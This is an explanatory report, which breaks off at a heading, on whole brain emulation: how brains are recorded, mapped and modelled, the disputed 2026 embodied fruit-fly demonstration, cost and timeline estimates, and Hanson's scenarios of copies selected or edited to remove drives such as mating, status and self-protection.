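# Whole brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence, and which human features would be kept or removed

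## What a brain emulation is and what it would mean to edit one

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to produce essentially the same outputs as that brain from the same inputs. To make one, engineers would scan the brain's structure, turn the scan into software and run it. Nobody has yet done this for a human being. Earlier writers spoke of "uploading" a mind. In *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), the neuroscientist Randal Koene recalls that he coined "whole brain emulation" on a mailing list in early 2000 because he thought "uploading" better suited the transfer of a mind from one medium to another. The economist Robin Hanson later shortened the new term to "em".

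Emulation is also a possible route to machine intelligence. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes it as copying biological intelligence without necessarily understanding it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a path independent of machine learning, with its own bottlenecks. An emulation starts as a copy of a person rather than being trained from scratch, so whoever runs it has to decide how much of that person to keep.

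### Emulation and simulation

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outward results, and an emulation if it also matches the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

A footnote in the roadmap defines simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f under a one-to-one pairing of the two systems' states.

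A brain probably can't even be simulated in the strict sense. Three neurons are enough for chaotic behaviour, in which tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The emulation may then diverge from the original, but only in ways that the original brain might have developed anyway.

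*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

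A simulation doesn't become an emulation just by being large. *CerebroSim* (2026) is about a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, roughly that of a human brain. But no one has mapped all the connections in a human brain, so no simulator can yet reproduce a particular person's wiring.

### What the copy has to carry

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when they excite it enough, fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another, and its strength determines how large an effect the signal has. Some changes in strength last for fractions of a second, but others last for hours or far longer, and neuroscientists think these lasting changes store much of what a person has learned.

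Neurons also communicate less directly through neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Dopamine can spread beyond the synapse that released it and reach others nearby. Glands around the body release other chemicals, called hormones, into the blood, and some of these act on the brain. Much of the body's chemical influence goes unnoticed until it reaches a region such as the hypothalamus and produces hunger or thirst.

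This chemistry matters as much as the wiring for a report about drives. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted about ten major neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals across synapses) and more than 200 neuromodulators, with more discovered each year. They judged that an emulation would probably have to include all the modulatory interactions because they affect mood, learning and perception. Zanichelli and colleagues write that current brain models still largely leave out neuromodulation.

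A poor copy could therefore lose or distort a drive before anyone decided to remove it. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected that most early models that were not quite good enough, for instance in simulating how hormones regulate emotion, would go mad or attempt suicide.

### Three steps and eleven levels

Sandberg and Bostrom divide brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning means preserving a brain, cutting it into pieces and imaging them finely enough to see the connections. In translation, software traces the cells through the images, identifies cell types and synapses, estimates how strongly each part acts on the others, and stores the result in a database. Simulation means running the model on a computer with some kind of body and surroundings, since people deprived of sensation and movement start to show mental deficits within days.

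Scientists don't yet know how much detail the model needs. The roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala brought to the workshop.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information and how the mind processes it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas and the links between them, common to the species |
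| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and their connections |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Level 3, plus the firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Level 4, plus currents, voltages, ion channels (pores in the cell membrane) and modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Level 5, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
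| 7 | Proteome | Level 6, plus protein concentrations and gene activity |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Level 7, plus how proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Level 8, plus where they sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Level 9, plus the position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

In an informal poll, the workshop participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6, which they thought would require a scan resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two were more hopeful about higher-level models, and two others suspected that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. Fiala put the minimum for capturing one individual's brain at level 4, while others said level 5. These were the opinions of a small group of interested people, and no experiment has settled the matter since. Zanichelli and colleagues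 still list which biological details are necessary as an unresolved question.

All of these choices rely on the hope that brains have what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that small-scale events hardly disturb large-scale ones. Computers have it, so a programmer can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations without following each electron. Brains may have a similar cut-off, but Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if they don't. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports a related argument by the physicist Richard Jones that emulation cannot succeed because a model would have to go down to the molecules.

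The level also affects what an editor would find in the file. A level 1 model would have parts with recognisable jobs, but its builders would first have to understand those jobs. Models at levels 4 to 6 need more computing power and much less theory, and they consist of an enormous list of cells, connections and chemical states, with no entry labelled "ambition" or "fear of death". A level 4 model doesn't even represent neuromodulators separately. Modulation enters at level 5 and neurotransmitter concentrations at level 6, so an editor who wanted to adjust either directly would need a model at least that detailed.

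### Porting a program nobody understands

In 1994, Hanson compared brain emulation to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. He gave a fuller version of the comparison in an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Suppose a useful program runs only on an old computer. A programmer could watch it run, guess how it works and write a new program that does the same job. Or the programmer could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Writing the emulator requires understanding the old machine but not the program. Similarly, Hanson says, engineers emulating a brain would need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the whole arrangement thinks.

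Emulating a brain would still take some understanding of it. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that the makers need little understanding of the whole system, but say they need enough to recognise which data matter and to test whether the result is right. How much they need is in dispute. *Superintelligence 18*, a later part of the same reading guide, leaves open whether the first working emulation would be of this low-level kind or would rely heavily on advanced cognitive neuroscience, as the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth has described.

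Porting a brain, if it works at all, copies everything in it, just as a company that ports a forty-year-old payroll program also gets its obsolete tax rules. Hanson told Horgan that ems would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, and would keep roughly the human range of desires even where these no longer served a purpose. A faithful copy of a person can therefore feel hunger, jealousy or fear. Its makers may not know which of its billions of parts to change to remove jealousy, because they could copy the brain without understanding how jealousy works.

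### Four ways to change a copy

Imagine that a firm has scanned a contract lawyer, the profession Hanson used as his example in 1994. As an emulation, she drafts excellent contracts, but she also misses her husband, resents a colleague's promotion, and objects when the firm proposes to run a copy of her for one afternoon and then end it. The firm would like her to draft more and have fewer of these feelings and objections. It could try four approaches, each requiring more understanding of the brain than the one before.

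Selection requires no such understanding, because it doesn't edit anyone. The firm scans several lawyers, watches them work, and makes more copies of the one who minds the work least. It can also start every copy from a state saved on a morning when she was rested and absorbed in her work. Hanson calculated that even a few lawyers willing to be copied for low pay could displace most of the profession, and he expected the values of the whole population to shift as a result. But the firm can only pick from minds that already exist, so if every good contract lawyer cares about promotion, selection will not produce one who doesn't.

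With a tweak, the firm changes a setting. It might weaken the response to one neuromodulator in one region, much as a drug would if it acted only where the doctor wanted. The firm has to know that the setting exists and be able to measure what the change does, but it doesn't have to know why. It can save the lawyer's state, try the change, compare the contracts, and restore the saved state if she becomes careless or miserable. Hanson foresaw this combination of drug-like changes and repeated runs from an identical start, and made clear that he was not recommending it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that people could not usefully reorganise emulations "beyond a limited set of tweaks", but the set need not be small, since his wage forecast supposes a thousand useful ones.

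Module removal goes further. The firm deletes a whole functional part, so it has to know where that part ends and what else depends on it. *How Human Are Meditators?* names a candidate, the default mode network, which is a set of brain regions associated with mind-wandering. Without it, the lawyer might stop drifting off mid-clause, but she might also stop noticing, while thinking about something else, that clause nine contradicts clause four. The firm would discover this loss only if its tests included a contract with that kind of flaw.

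In a redesign, the firm would rebuild the mind, perhaps keeping the lawyer's legal judgement but attaching it to a different system of motivation. Hanson's early essay mentions merging separate copies and splitting off "partials" of minds, but he thought the era of uploads would be over before anyone could do either. Sandberg and Bostrom give a reason to agree with him. People who understood the brain that well could probably use the knowledge to build artificial intelligence, which would remove some of the reasons for copying a lawyer.

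How soon the makers could move from tweaks to deeper changes depends largely on whether the brain has separable parts. In 2016 Hanson argued about this with Rafal Smigrodzki in a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*. Smigrodzki held that brains are modular and organise themselves by fairly few principles, so an editor with access to every cell could isolate a person's important memories and remove the clutter. He cited brain-machine interfaces, which use a few hundred electrodes to bypass whole structures and still move a limb. Hanson replied that this was a single case. He said that copying a brain gives you something like old compiled code without the readable source, and that nobody knows that brains are more modular than ordinary software.

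Hanson has the stronger argument on the evidence offered. Bypassing the last stages of a movement provides little evidence about whether one could remove envy and keep ambition. But his reply shows only that nobody knows, while his forecast of a long era of barely modified emulations depends on the brain being hard to take apart.

### Three drives

A drive is an inborn source of motivation, unlike the goals and habits a person learns later. The lawyer's wish to become a partner in the firm is a learned goal, while whatever made admiration pleasant to her is closer to a drive. Three drives seem the obvious candidates for removal from a working emulation, and her complaints involve all of them.

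Mating covers sexual desire and the attachment between partners. Emulations would reproduce by copying, so mating would lose its biological purpose. Hanson suggests that some emulations might have their sexuality suppressed, as in eunuchs, but expects the demand for sex and romantic bonds to persist.

People care about their social status, but that doesn't prove that the brain has a part devoted to it. *I don't think that theory [social status] explains quite as much as those people think it does* argues that genes could not specify so particular a goal, and attributes the concern to a broader "approval reward" instead. If that is right, an editor who tried to remove the lawyer's envy would interfere with her response to approval in general, including her client's.

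Self-protection includes fear, pain and the wish to go on existing. In Hanson's scenario, copying changes how ems see the last of these. They regard a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, and they don't call its ending death. This attitude might arise through selection or custom without any change to fear itself, so a copy of the lawyer could calmly accept that she will end that afternoon and still flinch from a fire.

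### Two kinds of likeness

Whether an emulation is still human after any of these changes may depend on what one compares. Structural likeness is how closely its parts and connections match those of a human brain. Behavioural likeness is how closely its words and actions match a human's. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) similarly distinguishes emulators, which model every level of a biological system, from simulators, which model only its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise use one set of scales for a model's outputs and another for features such as its connections, cell types and neuromodulation. The diary model scores well on some of the output scales and close to nothing on the second set. An edited emulation could instead match a human closely in structure but not in behaviour. If all the lawyer's neurons and synapses were left in place but a single neuromodulator were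 turned down far enough, she might sit in front of the contract without any wish to pick it up.

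## How a brain is copied, how far this has got, and whether AI has overtaken it

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap begins with a dead, preserved brain. Zanichelli and colleagues add an earlier step, recording neurons' activity while the animal is still alive. A scan shows which cells connect, but not how readily each one fires or how fast it recovers, and researchers need both measurements to build a model. The remaining steps in their pipeline are mapping the wiring, fitting a model and attaching a body.

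Most of the progress has come in animals with tiny brains: the roundworm *C. elegans* (about 300 neurons), the larval zebrafish (about 100,000) and the fruit fly (about 140,000). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are directly pursuing brain emulation.

### Recording a living brain

Electrodes can time a neuron's spikes to the millisecond, but they sample only the cells along their track, usually a few hundred to a few thousand. Microscopes cover far more cells. In calcium imaging, researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them. This method has covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, or roughly 1% of the mouse's brain. But the films often run at only 1 to 30 frames per second, too slow to separate the spikes of many neurons, and they last minutes or hours,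 usually with the animal's head clamped. A newer method, voltage imaging, records tens of thousands of neurons in the fish at close to spike speed, but so far only for short periods.

Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it crawls, according to Max Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report with Zanichelli (Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*). As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current software can follow.

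Mammals are much further off. Schons assumes that every neuron needs 200 measurements a second, which works out to 14 billion a second for a mouse brain and about 17 trillion for a human brain. Filming a million cells 20 times a second yields 20 million measurements a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future, because of physical limits that better engineering may not remove. They propose finding a rule that predicts activity from structure in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and then applying it to brains where they can measure only structure. Nobody has found this rule yet, and a human emulation would depend on it.

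### Mapping the wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers fix a dead brain chemically and photograph it with an electron microscope in sections a few tens of nanometres thick. Software traces the neurons through the images, and people then check its work for places where it has broken one neuron into pieces or fused two into one.

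By 2025 researchers had finished about ten connectomes of the worm and several of the adult fly or large parts of it, but none of a mammal. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes how Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, plans to use the same fast imaging across biology.

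Checking has been the slowest part. According to Schons, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron and can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Google Research has cut this work by a factor of about 80 with PATHFINDER, a tool trained on thousands of neurons that people had already verified. When the tracing software proposes to join two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how much the result looks like a real neuron. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, instead tags each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that neighbouring cells show up in different colours. It relies on expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue with a polymer like the one in nappies until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope.

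Prices had long been falling before these methods arrived. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron.

### Fitting a model and giving it a body

To turn a connectome into a working model, a modeller has to choose equations for the neurons. One of the simplest choices is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. Its voltage V changes according to

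τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I,

where V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the effect of incoming signals and τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, passes a signal to its neighbours and resets. More detailed models also track the ion channels or divide each neuron into several compartments. Even a fairly simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers, and the modeller tunes them until the model's activity resembles recordings from real animals.

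There are rarely enough recordings to do this. Many different settings can reproduce the same activity, so Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to switch chosen neurons on and off and measure what changes elsewhere. Researchers also need to record the activity and map the wiring in the same animal. In the most ambitious attempt, researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva as it performed tasks, then scanned its brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected its connectome in 2026.

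Computing power is less of an obstacle, as several very large simulations show. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In 2024 a team at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120th of natural speed. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show it. Each simulated neuron had an average of 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

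A group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has since shown that its supercomputer could run a network the size of the human cerebral cortex. In Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, the physicist Thomas Nowotny responds that people can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain".

The last step is to connect the model to a body, usually a virtual one, so that its outputs cause movement and the movement changes its sensory inputs. Researchers have done this with the worm, whose model reproduces basic crawling, and with the zebrafish, whose model turns to follow a moving scene. The hard part is deciding how much muscle force a given burst of firing should produce. Until someone measures that relationship, the modeller has to invent it or train a program to supply it. This was the main point of dispute in the field's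 most publicised result so far.

### The fruit fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed a connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a running model. They represented each neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit and made it excite or inhibit its neighbours based on its neurotransmitter, which software had already predicted from the microscope images.

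When the modellers fed artificial sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, activity spread through the wiring to the neurons that control feeding. The model's predictions of which neurons respond to particular sensations, and which pathways lead to feeding and to grooming the antennae, also agreed reasonably well with experiments on living flies. Much of what these circuits do can therefore be predicted from their wiring. But they produce short, stereotyped reflexes, and Schons notes that the modellers switched off most of the other neurons to keep them from disturbing the feeding circuit.

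Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, attached this model to a virtual body. In early March 2026 it released a video of the fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest and describes the work as an integration of parts that other groups had already published.

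The simulation runs in a loop. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts it into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn". The body, a published 87-joint model called NeuroMechFly, carries out these instructions for 15 milliseconds.

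| Behaviour | What the brain model contributes | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | One type of descending neuron sets forward speed and two others set steering | Controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs |
| Grooming | Virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae, which activate the grooming command | The body's controllers perform the movements |
| Feeding | Sugar neurons activate a motor neuron for the proboscis | Engineers chose how strongly each stimulus acts |
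| Vision | Activity from a separate model of the visual system enters the brain model | It has little effect on behaviour, and Eon calls it "somewhat decorative" |
| Escape | Neurons that detect approaching objects activate escape neurons | Eon had not yet connected these to the body |

Eon's engineers set the links between brain and body by hand, and describe some of the choices as somewhat arbitrary. They used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a real fly. They also left out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated steps.

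Two accuracy figures circulated with the video, and neither measures how closely the virtual fly resembles a real one. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reports that the earlier model, which had no body, predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* attributes the same figure to Eon, but as the match between the firing of virtual and real neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated body walks and grooms at "91% behavior accuracy". Eon's technical account contains neither number and describes no test that could have produced either.

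### What neuroscientists objected

The most damaging criticism was that the video would have looked much the same without the connectome. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes replacing the connectome with a script of three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. NeuroMechFly's controllers would turn those commands into convincing movements too. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn even badly timed signals into a step, and so hide the brain model's faults. The foundation, which itself works on brain emulation, wants tests of what happens inside the model. For example, an emulated fly should keep track of its heading with a ring of neurons, as a real fly does.

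Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a related point by experiment. Her team connected the worm's connectome to the fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them, and the fly walked. The preprint, *The digital sphinx*, warns that realistic behaviour can come from a brain model that is obviously wrong. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might produce a walking fly.

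Brunton's result applies less directly to Eon than the news coverage suggested. In her model, only the trained translator learned. The Transmitter reports that Eon used the same training technique to join its parts, but Eon says it chose the links by hand and that the walking controllers were the trained part. The preprint's reviewers also pointed out that Brunton's team hadn't tried replacing the worm's connectome with a scrambled one or a random network, so the worm's natural rhythms might have helped the fly to walk. The objection about the three-rule script doesn't depend on any of this, and Eon doesn't answer it in its account.

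Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, largely conceded the point about the word "upload". He told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report and owns shares in Eon. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who advises Eon, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted the comment.

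A newer map could let modellers remove one of the demonstration's shortcuts. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete connectome of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It has about 166,700 neurons by Nexithon Technologies' count, and it includes the nerve cord. Modellers can use it to try to follow a command from the brain through the circuits that move the legs, where Eon had to use a trained controller. They would still have to work out how those circuits drive the muscles, and the map doesn't add any rules for learning.

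### What a connectome leaves out

A living fly responds differently to a drop of sugar depending on whether it is hungry. Eon's engineers list hunger, arousal, mating, egg-laying and recent experience among the conditions that change a fly's responses, and say their model largely lacks such internal states. A connectome can show a path from the taste neurons to the mouth, but that path exists whether or not the fly is hungry.

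Some of the missing information is chemical, because electron microscope images show little about which receptors sit at a synapse or which neuromodulators reach it. Scientists can't easily fill the gap by recording living brains, because they have sensors for only a few of the hundreds of modulatory signals in these animals. Expansion microscopy should help, since it allows researchers to stain particular proteins, currently four to six at a time and up to about 20 in repeated rounds. They would still have to know in advance which proteins matter, because the process destroys the brain and they couldn't go back for one they had missed.

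A brain scan doesn't include most of the glands that release hormones, or the stomach, heart and skin, whose signals contribute to hunger, fear and pain. The builders of an emulation would have to supply substitutes and decide how strong to make them, so they would be setting the strength of some drives even if nobody had proposed an edit.

The rules by which synapses change are missing too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted online in 2026, distinguishes between how a neuron responds from moment to moment and how its connections change over hours and days. Most existing models cover only the first and keep every connection fixed. The memo estimates that a copy with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. The slower changes are difficult to measure because the methods that show single synapses in detail kill the tissue, so they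 can image each synapse only once.

The memo also predicts that a copy with slightly wrong rules might be coherent and recognisable, but drift in personality and emotional control like someone on a drug for years. The evidence it gives is that antidepressants, sleep loss and a small variation in a single enzyme all affect mood, memory or thinking, whereas people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. However, some of the memo's own examples, such as benzodiazepines, also change how neurons respond within the hour, so faulty chemistry could alter the copy from the start.

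These gaps probably matter more for drives than for skills. The contract lawyer's knowledge of law depends heavily on lasting changes in her synapses, and a good enough connectome would capture at least some of those. Her appetite, fear and sexual desire also depend on levels of hormones and neuromodulators, which rise and fall while the wiring stays much the same. Nobody has tested in any animal whether a copy made from wiring alone would keep more skill than drive, because nobody has an emulation with both.

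Even a model that met the field's own minimum standard could have this defect. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) requires a minimal emulation to include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, different cell types and activity at the speed of spikes. It doesn't require neuromodulation or learning. Schons separately sets a higher standard, which includes hormones, other modulatory systems and changes in the wiring, and says no existing model meets it.

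### Costs and dates

Cost estimates for a mouse connectome have fallen sharply since 2023, almost entirely because proofreading is expected to cost less. That year the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading the result by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues judged that automation had cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, which would make the total $400 million to $600 million using Wellcome's imaging estimate. Schons now thinks about $100 million could be enough, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions.

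| Estimate | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023, as Schons reports it | Connectome: $7.2–21.3 billion, up to 17 years | No estimate |
| Schons, 2026 | Connectome: $100 million to the low hundreds of millions, about five years | First connectome: about $100 billion |
| Schons, 2026 | Emulation: about $1 billion, in the 2030s | Emulation: tens of billions, by the late 2040s |
| The 2026 memo | No estimate | Scan alone: about $100 billion with electron microscopes, about $4 billion with improved expansion microscopy |

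Schons's cost figures for humans are slightly inconsistent, since his price for the first connectome is higher than his price for the whole first emulation. He bases the connectome figure on current equipment costs, so the emulation figure must assume that those costs fall. He calls his estimates optimistic and says that costs could easily be ten times higher. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer than he estimates and a human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, which extends his range for the human to nearly 2100. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites an older forecast by Sandberg with a median of 2064.

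All of Schons's dates also depend on someone first emulating the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, which he expects to take three to eight years and cost about $100 million.

The memo's lower price depends on equipment that doesn't exist yet. To scan a human brain in one year, a laboratory would need about 16,000 fast microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 people to prepare the tissue. The memo also wrongly says that 20 electron microscopes have scanned a whole mouse brain in about four years. Zanichelli and colleagues record only the single cubic millimetre, and Wellcome's similar figure was a projection.

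Schons expects that the makers of the first human emulation will have to combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't have any particular person's memories and character. Even if his schedule holds, the lawyer's employer would have to wait longer for an emulation of her.

### Hanson's bet against trained AI

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected emulations to arrive within about a century, and before human-level AI of any other kind. To estimate when AI would arrive, he had asked experienced researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, and saw no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

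The method doesn't require experts to guess a date, which they do badly. But they still have to judge a fraction of a distance whose total length nobody knew, and the method assumes that progress continues at a constant rate. It also relies on the experience of people in separate subfields, so it would miss a general technique that improved many subfields at once.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected in a 2016 review of the book that technology seldom reproduces a natural ability by copying the organism that has it. Schons compares today's language models to aircraft, which fly with jet engines and metal frames instead of feathers and flight muscles. Hanson's comparison with porting software suggests a reply, which is that people could copy a mind without understanding it, whereas they had to understand flight to build an aeroplane.

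The reply applies only to an AI that programmers must design piece by piece, and machine learning, like emulation, avoids that requirement. Engineers set up a network and a training procedure, and the procedure finds a working program that they don't fully understand. This removed the main advantage Hanson had claimed for emulation. Training also needed only text and computer chips, while emulation still required slicing and photographing a brain.

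By late 2026 trained AI was far ahead of brain emulation. Companies were selling access to models that could write software and professional documents, for $10 to $30 per million tokens according to the memo (a token is a word or part of one). The best-known emulation project had an emulated fly that couldn't form a memory. People may still argue about what counts as human-level, but progress in the ten years after Hanson's book didn't follow his straight line.

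### Whether emulation could still matter

The memo considers what emulation could contribute if AI as capable as people came first. It predicts such AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. The AI could take over the tracing and much of the analysis, but cells would still take months to grow and tissue would need weeks of chemical treatment. By the memo's estimate, learning how neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice another 2 to 4, and scanning and reconstructing a human brain 2 to 4 more. The total might be six months if everything worked the first time, but more than a year is more likely.

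Running the emulation would then take 20,000 top-end AI chips, by the memo's central estimate. Each chip rents for $2 an hour, so the total would be $40,000 an hour. An hour's worth of the emulated person's work would cost from $40,000 at human speed down to $8,000 at five times that speed, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. A trained AI model can draft a 2,000-word document for a few cents.

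Even the $40,000 may be too low, because memory is the limit and the memo's memory figures don't agree. The memo says an emulation would need 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips of 80 gigabytes each. A count of 20,000 chips is consistent only with the lower requirement that Zanichelli and colleagues give, 1 to 3 petabytes.

Compression might greatly reduce the price. By one published estimate cited in the memo, matching the brain's mental work would take several hundred to a thousand times less computing than simulating its biology. If engineers could reduce an emulation that far, in memory as well as in processing, an hour of work might cost roughly $40 to $130, less than the living lawyer charges. The memo expresses doubt that a compressed copy would stay faithful over months or years. The same engineers could also presumably build a specialised AI that drafted contracts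 for less.

So an employer who only wanted contracts would have little reason to use an emulation, even one with its unwanted drives removed. The memo concludes that emulations would have to be valuable for something that requires a human, such as a particular person's identity, values or way of thinking a question through. This weakens the commercial case for heavy editing, because edits that made the lawyer more like a drafting tool could also remove the reason to pay for her.

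Some people also argue that emulation could help people through the arrival of advanced AI. A government or laboratory might copy people it trusted and have the copies supervise AI systems. Researchers might improve an emulation step by step until it was far more intelligent than any human, in the hope that it kept its original values. They might also study an emulation as a working example of human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, because it could improve itself and perhaps prevent a disaster caused by AI. But it argues that a research programme would probably stop partway, having learned enough about the brain to speed up ordinary AI but not enough to emulate anyone. Someone who replied to the LessWrong version mostly agrees, but thinks whole-brain connectomics would do more good than harm.

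The memo gives reasons to doubt all three uses. Human overseers with AI tools would be cheaper than emulated ones. Small chemical changes already alter personality, so a large increase in intelligence might change a person's values. And researchers can study living people's values without a fatal brain scan. On the danger of speeding up AI, the memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

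According to the memo, emulation has its best chance if governments agree to halt AI development, giving emulation time to catch up. Spending money now would then matter only if it got emulations finished just before the agreement collapsed. Suppose the agreement has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations would take T months, and early spending saves Δ months. The probability that the saving makes the difference is then about hΔe^(−hT), which peaks at Δ/(eT) when h = 1/T. Saving 0.3 months on a 12-month project gives a peak of 0.9%, but the memo's more realistic estimate is 0.3%.

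It then multiplies by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all and a 10% chance that governments could manage the halt. It assumes that, if both hold, having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Spending $100 million would then reduce the overall risk by 0.0003 percentage points. The memo concludes that this is probably not worth the money, though spending $10 million might be. The two 10% figures are guesses, and raising both to 50% would make the estimated benefit 25 times as large.

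## Changing emulations by choosing whom to scan and copy

The average emulation could differ greatly from the average human even if nobody edited any of them. Suppose a firm scans a hundred accountants, one of whom hardly cares about promotion. If the firm makes a million copies of her and one of each of the others, almost every accountant it runs will hardly care about promotion, though each is still a faithful copy of a person. The firm could start doing this as soon as emulation worked. In 1994 Hanson suspected that selection would be enough, because people's values already vary so much that employers could find the workers they wanted without resorting to drugs or torture.

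### How values would spread

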